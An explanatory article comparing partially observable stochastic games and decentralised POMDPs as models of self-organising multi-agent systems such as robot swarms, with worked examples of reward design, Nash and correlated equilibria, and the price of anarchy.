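# Partially observable stochastic games and Dec-POMDPs as models of self-organising multi-agent systems

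## Self-organising systems and the models used to describe them

A self-organising system is a group whose overall order arises from local interactions among its members, without a leader or outside controller. Ant colonies, flocks of birds and some teams of robots are examples. To analyse or program such a group, researchers often treat each member as an agent, meaning a decision maker that observes part of its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Two mathematical models fit this description. In a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), each agent has its own reward function, while in a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), all agents share one. Researchers disagree about which model better describes a self-organising system because they disagree about whether the members of a swarm have interests of their own or only a common one.

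### What self-organisation means

A widely used definition comes from *Self-Organization in Biological Systems*, by Scott Camazine and five co-authors, and is quoted at length in *Definition Self-Organisation*, from the German environmental research centre UFZ. A process counts as self-organisation when a system-wide pattern comes solely from many interactions among the system's parts, with no external influence imposing the order. The parts follow rules that use only local information, without reference to the overall pattern. Their interactions can be indirect, as when one individual changes the environment and that change alters what another individual does. Biologists call this indirect coordination stigmergy.

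Nest building is the usual animal example of self-organisation. Bees, ants and termites have queens, but no single insect plans or directs the building. According to Penn Engineering's *No Plan, No Problem*, each worker responds to cues such as warmth or the presence or absence of building material, and their combined work produces the structure.

A Harvard team led by L. Mahadevan modelled a group of robots on social insects. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, reports that the robots complete tasks without central control. They can start a structure, build it up and take it apart again, and only their local transport behaviour has to change for them to switch between building and dismantling.

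Camazine's definition does not involve goals or rewards, and it fits crystals and vortices about as well as it fits ants. A researcher who models a swarm as a set of decision makers therefore adds an account of what each member is trying to achieve. The vocabulary for that account comes from the theory of sequential decisions and is easiest to follow starting with a single agent.

### One agent: states, actions, rewards and policies

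In *Toward multi-target self-organizing pursuit in a partially observable Markov game*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained their robots on a task in which a robot searches a bounded grid for stationary targets. At each step the robot moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. It finds a target by moving onto the target's cell, and the target then disappears. The task ends when no targets remain or time runs out.

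The *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the positions of the robot and the remaining targets. An *action* is one of the five moves. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. On the grid the next state is certain, but a robot with slipping wheels might end up in the wrong cell one time in ten. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action, such as one point for finding a target and zero otherwise. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic or assign probabilities to several actions.

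These components form a Markov decision process (MDP) if the agent can observe the whole state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

An agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. In most versions of the model, later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods by which agents learn policies from the rewards they receive, writes the total from the present step onwards as

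$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps ahead and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With $\gamma = 0$ it considers only the next reward. For tasks with no natural end, such as a swarm that gathers food indefinitely, researchers sometimes drop the discount and maximise the average reward instead.

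### Partial observation

A real robot rarely knows the full state. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, each robot perceives an 11-by-11 square of cells centred on itself. On a 40-by-40 grid, for instance, that square covers 121 of the 1,600 cells. An empty square in the north looks the same as an empty square in the south, although the right move may differ between the two.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state changes as in an MDP, but the agent receives only an *observation* of it, which may be incomplete, noisy or both. A rule that chooses an action from the current observation alone is often too crude. For example, a robot that remembers having just swept the northern half of the grid should behave differently from one that has not swept it, even if both are looking at empty cells. A policy in a POMDP therefore maps the agent's whole history of observations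 and actions to an action.

An agent that knows how the world works can compress this history into a *belief state*, a probability for each state the world might be in, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every observation. Acting well may include actions that bring no direct reward but provide useful information, as when a robot walks to a landmark to work out its own location.

### Several agents with separate rewards

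Models with several decision makers are older than most of these terms. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced a game that moves from state to state as the players act. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. At each step, all players act at the same time. The current state and the players' combined choice, called the *joint action*, determine each player's payoff and the probability of each next state. If only one player's choices matter, the game reduces to an MDP.

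Shapley's original games were narrower than the modern ones that matter for swarms. According to the entry *Stochastic game* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, they had two players with exactly opposed payoffs, and every step carried some chance of ending the game. Shapley proved that such games have a stable solution in which each player's choice depends only on the current state. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Fink later extended the existence result to any number of players and to *general-sum* games, whose payoffs need be neither opposed nor identical.

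When one of two robots on the search grid finds a target, the designer could give a point to the finder alone, which is an *individual reward*, or a point to both robots, which is a *shared reward*. The grid, the moves and the targets are the same in either case, but a robot with an individual reward gains by reaching a target just before its neighbour does, while a robot with a shared reward gains nothing by this and would do better to search somewhere else.

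To each robot, the other robots are part of the environment, since their moves affect what happens next. When they learn and change their policies, the environment seems to change too, even though the rules of the grid stay fixed. A policy that used to work may then fail for no reason that the robot can observe.

In a POSG, several agents act at once, each on the basis of its own history of partial observations, and each receives its own reward. A Dec-POMDP is a POSG in which all agents have the same reward function. In either model, a *joint policy* is a list of policies, one for each agent.

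### Best response, Nash equilibrium and Pareto improvement

"The best policy" has a clear meaning for a single agent but not for several agents whose rewards differ, because how well a policy does depends on what the other agents do, and an outcome that suits one agent may not suit another. Game theorists use several narrower concepts instead.

A *best response* is a policy that earns an agent as much as possible, in its own reward, against a given set of policies for all the others. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration. The police hold two prisoners in separate cells, and each prisoner can stay silent or implicate the other. In Murphy's version they serve the following sentences, with the first prisoner's years given first:

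| | Second stays silent | Second implicates |
|---|---|---|
| First stays silent | 1 and 1 | 5 and 0 |
| First implicates | 0 and 5 | 3 and 3 |

If the second prisoner stays silent, the first serves one year by staying silent and none by implicating the other. If the second implicates the first, the first serves five years by staying silent and three by implicating the other. Implicating the other is the first prisoner's best response in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the second.

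A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others', so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In the only equilibrium here, both prisoners implicate each other and serve three years. John Nash proved in 1950 that every one-shot game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, although the players may have to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player must choose all three moves with equal probability.

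Both prisoners would prefer to serve one year rather than three, so moving from mutual accusation to mutual silence is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. But neither prisoner can make this change alone, and once both are silent, each has a reason to accuse the other. An equilibrium, though stable, can therefore be worse for every agent than another possible outcome.

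A Pareto improvement must also leave no agent worse off. If a new traffic rule helps ninety-nine robots but slightly reduces the hundredth's working time, it is not a Pareto improvement, however large the total gain. A designer who cares only about the total would still adopt the rule.

Some games have more than one equilibrium. Murphy also discusses a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart, though one prefers the opera and the other football. Going together to either event is an equilibrium, so stability alone does not determine where they should go. Switching from one event to the other is not a Pareto improvement, because it leaves one of them less happy.

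All three ideas also apply to games played over time. Each row or column of the table then represents a complete policy, and each entry gives an agent's expected total reward when everyone follows the chosen policies.

### Two views of a swarm's rewards

Sun and colleagues chose to model self-organising systems as partially observable Markov games, another name for POSGs, rather than as Dec-POMDPs. They write that all agents in a Dec-POMDP are fully cooperative because they aim to maximise one collective reward. In a general self-organising system, however, "even collaborative agents have unequal rewards" and must balance the benefit of the swarm against their own. They conclude that the POSG is closer to the swarm intelligence found in nature.

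In *Swarms can be rational*, the roboticist Gal Kaminka (2025) takes the opposite starting point and models a swarm with a common objective as a team game, in which every member receives the same collective reward. Kaminka points out that members cannot measure that reward. A robot far from the nest does not know how many items the others have brought home, so it has to act on some local substitute, and a poor substitute can make it act against the collective interest. Robots entering a crowded nest should back off to let others out, but a robot that counts only its own working time will push forward, and the swarm will collect less. Kaminka therefore redesigns the individual reward so that a robot which maximises it also serves the collective one. Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, likewise describe robots that "share a common goal".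 They concede that the shared reward is a theoretical abstraction, since no real robot receives it, and they give each robot an individual reward as a practical means of pursuing the goal.

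## The definitions of the two models

The Dec-POMDP follows from the POSG by a single restriction on the rewards, so the more general model comes first.

### The partially observable stochastic game

According to the textbook chapter *State Uncertainty*, the POSG is closely related to the games with imperfect information that Harold Kuhn described in 1953. Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, introduced it to artificial intelligence. In another version of that paper, with a fourth author, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues write the definition as a tuple, or ordered list, of seven components:

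$$\langle I, S, b_0, \{A_i\}, \{O_i\}, P, \{R_i\} \rangle$$

- $I$ is a finite set of agents, numbered from 1 to $n$.
- $S$ is a finite set of states.
- $b_0$ gives the probability of each state at the start.
- $A_i$ is the finite set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes up a joint action $\vec{a} = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$.
- $O_i$ is the finite set of observations that agent $i$ can receive. One observation for each agent makes up a joint observation $\vec{o} = \langle o_1, \dots, o_n \rangle$.
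- $P$ contains the transition and observation probabilities. $P(s', \vec{o} \mid s, \vec{a})$ is the probability that joint action $\vec{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and joint observation $\vec{o}$.
- $R_i$ is the reward function of agent $i$. It assigns a number to every combination of a state and a joint action.

Since $R_i$ depends on the joint action, one agent's reward can depend on the actions of all the others. $P$ covers the observations of all agents jointly, so their errors may be correlated. In an example from *State Uncertainty*, two caregivers look after a baby who is either hungry or sated. Both hear the same unreliable crying, so either both are misled or neither is. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) describes the "decentralised tiger" problem, a standard test case in which two agents stand before two doors and listen for a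 tiger behind one of them. Each agent hears the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other, so both are right 72% of the time.

The game proceeds in stages, and the number of stages is its *horizon*. At each stage all agents act at once, the state changes, and each agent receives its own part of the joint observation. It does not see the other agents' actions or observations. By stage $t$, agent $i$ has only its own history to go on:

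$$(a_{i,0}, o_{i,1}, a_{i,1}, o_{i,2}, \dots, a_{i,t-1}, o_{i,t})$$

Agent $i$ uses its policy $\pi_i$ to choose an action based on this history. If the policy is deterministic, the observations alone are enough, because the agent can work out its past actions from them.

For a game of $h$ stages, the value of a joint policy $\pi = \langle \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n \rangle$ to agent $i$ is its expected total reward:

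$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R_i(s_t, \vec{a}_t)\right]$$

Each agent aims to maximise its own $V_i$. Oliehoek and Amato call such agents self-interested, which here means only that $R_i$ is the standard for judging agent $i$'s policy. The definition allows $R_i$ to count benefits to other agents.

Some definitions split $P$ into a transition function and an observation function, some include a discount factor in the tuple, and some let the reward also depend on the next state. These choices make little difference to what the model can express.

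### The restriction to a shared reward

A Dec-POMDP is a POSG that satisfies one further condition:

$$R_i = R \quad \text{for all } i \in I$$

The set of reward functions $\{R_i\}$ then reduces to a single function $R$, and the values $V_1, \dots, V_n$ to a single value $V$. All agents therefore rank the joint policies in the same order, so it makes sense to look for the best one.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues introduced the Dec-POMDP in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* by dividing control of a single-agent POMDP among several agents, rather than by restricting a game. Their tuple for two agents has two sets of actions and two sets of observations, but only one reward function. It also includes a horizon and a threshold $K$, because they wanted to know how hard it is to decide whether any joint policy earns at least $K$.

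The restriction does not change $P$, so under a given joint policy, every sequence of states, actions and observations has the same probability in the Dec-POMDP as in a POSG with the same $P$. Oliehoek and Amato point out that methods for computing these probabilities therefore apply to both models, even where methods for finding a solution do not.

A common goal also does not give the agents common knowledge. In Oliehoek and Amato's main example, two robots share the goal of removing as much rubbish as possible from an office. It takes one robot to empty a small bin and both to empty a large one. One robot may find that the large bin beside it is full while the other, out of sight, finds a small bin empty. Neither knows what the other has seen, and the robot at the large bin cannot tell whether the other is coming to help.

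"Decentralised" describes how the agents act, not necessarily how their policies are computed. A single planner that knows the full tuple may compute all the policies in advance, but once the agents start, each must act on its own history.

The tuple alone does not express this last condition. Oliehoek and Amato observe that if the agents could broadcast every observation instantly, without penalty or error, the problem would become centralised but its tuple would be the same as the Dec-POMDP's. They therefore add to the definition a description of the agents' information, which specifies that each agent receives only its own observations. In a POSG, too, each agent's policy depends only on its own history.

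Agents can still communicate in either model if the modeller includes the means of communication in the actions and observations. For example, one agent can pass a message to another through the state of the environment by marking a blackboard that the other can see. Stigmergy in social insects works the same way. Some researchers instead add a separate set of messages to the Dec-POMDP, but Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, proved that this does not enlarge the class of problems the model can represent.

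Rewards affect whether agents use an available communication channel. *State Uncertainty* notes that competitors may have no incentive to share information, while agents whose rewards agree to some degree may be inclined to communicate.

### One channel with two reward functions

The tuple changes little between the two models, as a small problem from communication networks shows. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues tested their algorithm on two nodes that broadcast messages over a shared channel, a problem they took from Ooi and Wornell. The channel can carry only one message at a time. Each node has a buffer with room for one message, and at every step it chooses to send or wait. If both send, the messages collide and stay in their buffers. When a node succeeds in sending, its buffer refills by the next step with probability 0.9 for node 1 and 0.1 for node 2.

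At the end of each step, each node receives a noisy observation, either "collision" or "no collision". Each agent has 2 actions and 2 possible observations, and the problem has 5 states. Four of the states are the combinations of full and empty buffers at the two nodes. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues do not describe the fifth. Oliehoek and Amato present a later version with only the four buffer states and with 5 possible observations per agent, which also tell a node whether its own buffer is full.

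In the original problem, both nodes receive a reward of 1 when a message gets through and 0 otherwise. Because they share this reward, the channel is a Dec-POMDP. It becomes a POSG with unequal rewards if each node instead receives a reward of 1 only when its own message gets through. The table shows both reward functions for a step that begins with both buffers full.

| Node 1 | Node 2 | Next state | Shared reward | Node 1's individual reward | Node 2's individual reward |
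|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends | Waits | Both full (0.9) or only node 2 full (0.1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Waits | Sends | Both full (0.1) or only node 1 full (0.9) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sends | Sends | Both full | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits | Waits | Both full | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three columns are the same in both models. In this example, the shared reward equals the sum of the individual rewards, although neither definition requires that.

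The two reward functions can rank the same joint policies differently. Suppose that the channel runs for four steps, that both buffers start full, and that an empty buffer has the same chance of refilling at every step. If node 1 always sends and node 2 always waits, the expected number of messages delivered is

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.7$$

and all of them belong to node 1. If node 2 sends at the first step and node 1 at the other three, node 1's first message is still in its buffer when its turn comes, and the expected total is

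$$1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8$$

of which 2.8 belong to node 1 and 1 to node 2. Under the shared reward the second joint policy is better for both nodes, by 0.1. Under individual rewards it is better for node 2 by 1 and worse for node 1 by 0.9. Which joint policies are stable under each reward function is a separate matter, and it depends on what each node could gain by changing its own policy.

### Reward as objective and reward as signal

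The reward function $R$ in a Dec-POMDP is an *objective*, a standard for comparing joint policies. A planner can compute the expected total reward of a joint policy from the tuple before any agent has moved, and the agents need not receive the reward themselves. Oliehoek and Amato state that the agents do not observe the rewards while acting and need not learn the total even when the task is over.

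This convention matters because seeing the reward would give agents extra information. In the tiger problem, suppose one agent listens while the other opens the tiger's door. The team's reward for that step is −101, which is −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. The listener hears only an uninformative sound, so it cannot tell that the other agent opened a door, but it could if it saw the −101. Similarly, on the broadcast channel, a node that waited and then saw a shared reward of 1 would be certain that the other node had delivered a message, even though its own observation is noisy. A modeller who wants agents to see their rewards should therefore include them in the observations $O_i$.

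In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward is usually also a *signal* that the agent uses to improve its policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the restriction $R_i = R$ takes one line of code in a simulator, which then returns the same number to every agent. The simulator has access to the full state and can compute that number easily. After training, the agents can act on their observations alone.

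Kaminka's point that a robot cannot measure what the whole swarm has achieved therefore concerns the signal each robot receives, not the objective. This is a serious obstacle for robots that must learn while they work, but it does not show that a Dec-POMDP is the wrong description of their task, because the definition does not require robots to measure the shared reward.

The distinction also complicates comparisons between shared and individual rewards. In the formal model, replacing one with the other changes only the objective. In a learning experiment, it usually also changes the information available to the agents. A node that learns from its own deliveries gets clearer information about its behaviour than one that learns from total deliveries, which combine its own success with its neighbour's. If agents with individual rewards learn faster, the reason may be the better information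 rather than the different objective.

### Neighbouring models

The POSG, the Dec-POMDP and their fully observable counterparts differ in whether the agents share a reward and whether each agent can see the state.

| | One shared reward | A reward function for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent observes the state | Multiagent Markov decision process (MMDP) | Stochastic game |
| Each agent has its own partial observations | Dec-POMDP | POSG |

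In *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) call the shared-reward form of the stochastic game a team Markov game. Each model on the left is a special case of the one to its right, and each model in the upper row is a special case of the one below it. For example, a POSG becomes a stochastic game if every agent observes the true state after every step. Garrido-Merchán adds that neither the Dec-POMDP nor the stochastic game contains the other. The problems that belong to both are exactly the MMDPs.

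An MMDP is much like a single-agent problem because every agent sees the same state. A planner can choose a joint action for each state and give each agent its part of the plan, so every agent knows what the others are about to do. In a Dec-POMDP, an agent lacks this knowledge because the others act on histories it has never seen.

The decentralised Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP, lies between the two. It is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations always determine the state. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues express this as a function $J$ with $J(o_1, o_2) = s'$ for every pair of observations that can occur on reaching state $s'$. A team of robots is an example if the state consists of the robots' positions and each robot knows its own position exactly. The later version of the broadcast channel is also a Dec-MDP if each node reads its own buffer correctly, because the state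 consists of the two buffers. The original version is not, because two reports of "no collision" are compatible with several combinations of full and empty buffers. Despite the model's name, each agent in a Dec-MDP still has only a partial view, and the reward is defined as in the general Dec-POMDP.

The interactive POMDP also differs in that it describes the situation from one agent's point of view. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) replaces the state with an *interactive state*, which consists of the state of the world and a model of the other agent. On the channel, node 1 would keep a probability for each combination of buffer contents and possible model of node 2. A model of node 2 may include what node 2 believes about node 1, which may include what node 1 believes about node 2, and so on without end. Cutting this hierarchy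 off at a fixed level makes the calculation possible. At the lowest level, an agent treats the others as noise in its environment.

An interactive POMDP can describe both cooperative and competing agents, and its solution is one agent's best response to its beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi considered Nash equilibrium insufficient for controlling an agent because a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium does not specify what an agent should do if it expects others to deviate from it. The POSG and the Dec-POMDP, by contrast, describe all agents from outside, and solution methods usually search for all agents' policies at once.

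### One tuple with two names

Garrido-Merchán calls the match between a Dec-POMDP and a POSG with a shared reward a definitional identity, meaning there is nothing to prove. The model has two names because researchers in two traditions asked different questions. The planning literature grew out of operations research, where the usual problem is to control a system as well as possible. Planning researchers named the model after what makes control difficult, which is that it is decentralised and the agents observe only part of the state, and they looked for an optimal joint policy. Game theorists started from players who may want different things. They treated a shared payoff as a special case and looked for equilibria.

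Control theorists use yet another name, "dynamic team". *Optimal transmission policies for two-user multiple access broadcast using dynamic team theory* (Mahajan, 2010) models a two-user broadcast channel this way. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2009) acknowledge that researchers had recognised the Dec-POMDP model for decades, citing work by Witsenhausen from the 1970s.

The choice of name has never strictly followed the field. *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs* (Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues, 2004) uses the game theorists' name for teams of robots, a typical subject of the planning literature. Every Dec-POMDP is also a POSG, so agents in a model called a POSG may have the same rewards or different ones. The robots in the 2004 paper have the same rewards, whereas Sun and colleagues use the name for systems whose members have different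 rewards.

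## Optimal joint policies and equilibria

The agents in a Dec-POMDP all rank joint policies in the same order, so the problem is to find the best one. In a POSG, the agents' rankings may differ, and Oliehoek and Amato conclude that "optimality is no longer defined" for joint policies. Researchers look for an equilibrium instead, most often a Nash equilibrium according to *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024). A game may have many equilibria.

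### The formal conditions

A joint policy $\pi^*$ of a Dec-POMDP is optimal if

$$V(\pi^*) \ge V(\pi) \quad \text{for every joint policy } \pi.$$

Several joint policies may meet this condition, but they all have the same value. If the horizon is finite, at least one of them is deterministic. This is because the value of a randomised joint policy is an average of the values of the deterministic joint policies that the agents may end up following, and an average cannot exceed its largest term.

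For a POSG, let $(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$ stand for the joint policy in which agent $i$ switches to $\pi_i'$ and all other agents keep their policies from $\pi$. Then $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$V_i(\pi) \ge V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i'.$$

An optimal joint policy performs at least as well as every other joint policy, including those in which every agent behaves differently, while an equilibrium requires only that no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone.

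*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) uses a looser version of the Nash equilibrium, the $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual silence is an approximate equilibrium with $\epsilon$ equal to one year, because a prisoner can shorten their sentence by at most one year by accusing the other.

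A POSG with a finite horizon always has a Nash equilibrium, because one can write the game as a table of every agent's deterministic policies and apply Nash's theorem for one-shot games. The agents may have to randomise in equilibrium, whereas a Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic.

If there are several equilibria, Oliehoek and Amato would prefer a Pareto optimal one. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) defines an equilibrium as Pareto optimal if no other equilibrium makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Because this definition compares equilibria only with each other, mutual accusation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies as the only equilibrium, even though both prisoners would be better off if both stayed silent.

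### One step of the broadcast channel

Suppose that both nodes on the broadcast channel have full buffers and only one step remains. Under the shared reward, both nodes receive the number in the table:

| | Node 2 sends | Node 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 sends | 0 | 1 |
| Node 1 waits | 1 | 0 |

The only equilibria in deterministic policies are the two in which exactly one node sends. Both are optimal, because the reward is at its maximum of 1. If both nodes send or both wait, either can raise the reward from 0 to 1 by switching, so neither outcome is an equilibrium. There is also a randomised equilibrium, in which each node sends with probability 0.5. A message then gets through half the time, and neither node can improve on this alone, because whichever action it chooses, the other node does the opposite half the time.

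Now suppose that each node receives a reward only for its own message. Node 1's reward comes first:

| | Node 2 sends | Node 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 sends | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Node 1 waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Sending *weakly dominates* waiting: it is never worse for the node and sometimes better. If one node sends, the other gets 0 whether it sends or waits, so both sending is an equilibrium, although nothing gets through. The two outcomes with one sender remain equilibria, since the waiting node would only cause a collision by sending. Discarding weakly dominated policies, a common way to shrink a game, would remove both good equilibria here and keep the bad one.

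If the nodes can randomise, the game has infinitely many equilibria. A pair of policies is an equilibrium exactly when at least one node is certain to send. If the other node sends with probability $q$, the expected number of messages delivered is $1 - q$, which ranges from 0 to 1.

The deadlock is no longer an equilibrium when the horizon is longer. Suppose there are two steps and both nodes plan to send at each. If node 1 waits at the first step instead, node 2's message gets through, and node 2's buffer is empty at the second step with probability 0.9. Node 1 can then expect to deliver 0.9 messages rather than none, so sending at both steps is not its best response.

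The nodes' interests still conflict, however. Bernstein and colleagues computed an optimal joint policy for four steps, starting from full buffers, and found that it delivers 3.89 messages on average. A fixed schedule achieves this total if node 2 sends at the second step and node 1 at the other three. Node 1's buffer then has two chances to refill before the third step, and the expected total is

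$$1 + 1 + 0.99 + 0.9 = 3.89.$$

Under individual rewards, this schedule is not an equilibrium. Node 2 would gain by also sending at the fourth step, when its buffer is full with probability 0.19 and node 1's is empty with probability 0.1. On average, node 2 would deliver 0.019 more messages, while collisions would reduce node 1's deliveries by 0.171.

### Correlated equilibrium

Agents that all see the same random signal can also base their actions on it. Suppose both nodes see a coin toss, and node 1 sends on heads and node 2 on tails. One message gets through on each toss, and each node delivers half of the messages on average. Even with individual rewards, neither node gains by ignoring the coin, because a node that should wait knows the other is sending.

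This is a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a joint action $a$ from a known probability distribution $\sigma$ and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every agent does best to obey, given that the others obey:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\left[u_i(\phi_i(a_i), a_{-i})\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\left[u_i(a)\right] \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every rule } \phi_i.$$

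Here $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, and $\phi_i$ is any rule for replacing the recommended action with another. In a game with several steps, each "action" in the formula is a complete policy. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent of each other.

Agents can do better by correlating their actions than in any Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán shows this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Both get 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The best Nash equilibrium for the pair is a randomised one with a combined payoff of 9.33. Suppose a mediator tells both to swerve half the time, and otherwise tells one driver, chosen at random, to go straight and the other to swerve. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and so gets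 7 by obeying and would get 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve expects 4.67 from either action and has no reason to disobey. The combined payoff rises to 10.5. However, this requires every agent to be able to receive the signal while acting.

In a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP, a shared signal cannot raise the optimal value, because a random mixture of joint policies is worth no more than the best policy in the mixture. But Oliehoek and Amato point out that such a signal can help agents with a small, fixed memory by letting them correlate their random choices.

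### Social welfare and the price of anarchy

A designer may care about how well the whole group does. The usual measure is *social welfare*, the sum of the agents' values:

$$W(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i(\pi).$$

An alternative criterion is the value to the worst-off agent. The two criteria can differ greatly when agents have individual rewards, but in a Dec-POMDP they always rank joint policies in the same order because every agent has the same value.

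The *price of anarchy* is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. The *price of stability* is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. In the one-step channel with individual rewards, the highest possible welfare is 1, which the best equilibrium achieves, and the worst equilibrium has a welfare of 0. The price of stability is therefore 1 and the price of anarchy is infinite. The nodes could achieve the highest welfare with their existing rewards if they could settle on the best equilibrium.

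Sometimes even the best equilibrium is inefficient. In an example from traffic theory, many drivers choose between two roads. The first always takes one hour, and the second takes a fraction of an hour equal to the fraction of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and spends an hour. If half of the drivers took each road, the average would be 45 minutes, the lowest possible. Because shorter times are better, the ratio is inverted to equilibrium time over optimal time, which gives a price of anarchy of 4/3. The price of stability is also 4/3, so choosing a different equilibrium would not help. Reducing the average would require changing the drivers' incentives, for instance through a toll.

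### Bad equilibria under a shared reward

A shared reward removes conflicts of interest, but it does not guarantee a good result. Suppose that two foragers each choose between two feeding sites without seeing the other's choice. They share the following reward:

| | Second picks A | Second picks B |
|---|---|---|
| First picks A | 10 | 0 |
| First picks B | 0 | 6 |

The game has an equilibrium where both foragers pick A and another where both pick B. Two foragers at B would each prefer to be at A together, but if one switches alone, the shared reward falls from 6 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each picks A with probability 3/8, for an expected reward of 3.75. The price of anarchy is therefore 10/3.75, or about 2.7, even though the foragers share the same reward.

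Every optimal joint policy of a Dec-POMDP is a Nash equilibrium. To prove this, suppose that $\pi^*$ is optimal but not an equilibrium. Some agent $i$ then has a policy $\pi_i'$ with

$$V(\pi_i', \pi^*_{-i}) > V(\pi^*).$$

But $(\pi_i', \pi^*_{-i})$ is a joint policy, and no joint policy can have a higher value than $\pi^*$, which is a contradiction. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) credits this point to Marschak and Radner's 1972 work on teams. The contradiction follows from the inequality only if the agents share a reward. When rewards differ, a change that benefits agent $i$ may harm the others, as node 2's extra transmission does.

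Not every equilibrium is optimal. Both foragers picking B is an equilibrium, but meeting at A has a higher reward. The difference in value can be arbitrarily large. If the reward for meeting at A were 1,000 instead of 10, meeting at B would still be an equilibrium worth 6.

Partial observation can produce bad equilibria too. In a problem from Garrido-Merchán, two rescuers must each enter one of two doors, and a victim is equally likely to be behind either. Each rescuer gets a private signal that points to the right door with probability 0.8. The team scores 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one and −20 if they split up. If both follow their signals, the expected score is

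$$0.64 \times 10 - 0.04 \times 10 - 0.32 \times 20 = -0.4.$$

If both rescuers ignore their signals and always go left, the expected score is 0, which is the best they can do. Following the signals is also an equilibrium. If only one rescuer switches to always going left, that rescuer will often end up alone and the expected score falls to −7, so they gain only if both stop following their signals together.

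Some planning algorithms stop at equilibria of this kind. In *alternating maximisation*, a planner fixes all policies but one, finds the best response for the remaining agent, then does the same for the next agent. Because every change raises the same shared value, the process ends at a Nash equilibrium, but Oliehoek and Amato warn that this equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. In the decentralised tiger problem, if the first agent opens the left door without listening, the second agent's best response is to open the left door too. Planners therefore often restart the search from several random joint policies.

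The members of a swarm often run identical programs. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams* proves that if interchangeable agents share a reward and no small change to their common policy raises it, their joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. No agent can then raise the reward by changing only its own policy, even by a large change. But using identical policies may limit the reward the agents can reach. On the one-step channel, if both nodes send with the same probability $p$, one message gets through with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5. To reach the optimum of 1, the nodes must behave differently, so they need something to tell them apart, such as an identity number or different observations.

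### What agents reach by learning locally

Agents that learn from their own experience may never arrive at a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán considers Nash equilibrium a sound test of consistency but a poor target for learning. In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied learning rules under which each agent knows its own payoffs and sees the others' behaviour but does not know their payoffs. They proved that no such rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game if it is smooth, deterministic and without memory. Some rules that use memory and randomness do better.

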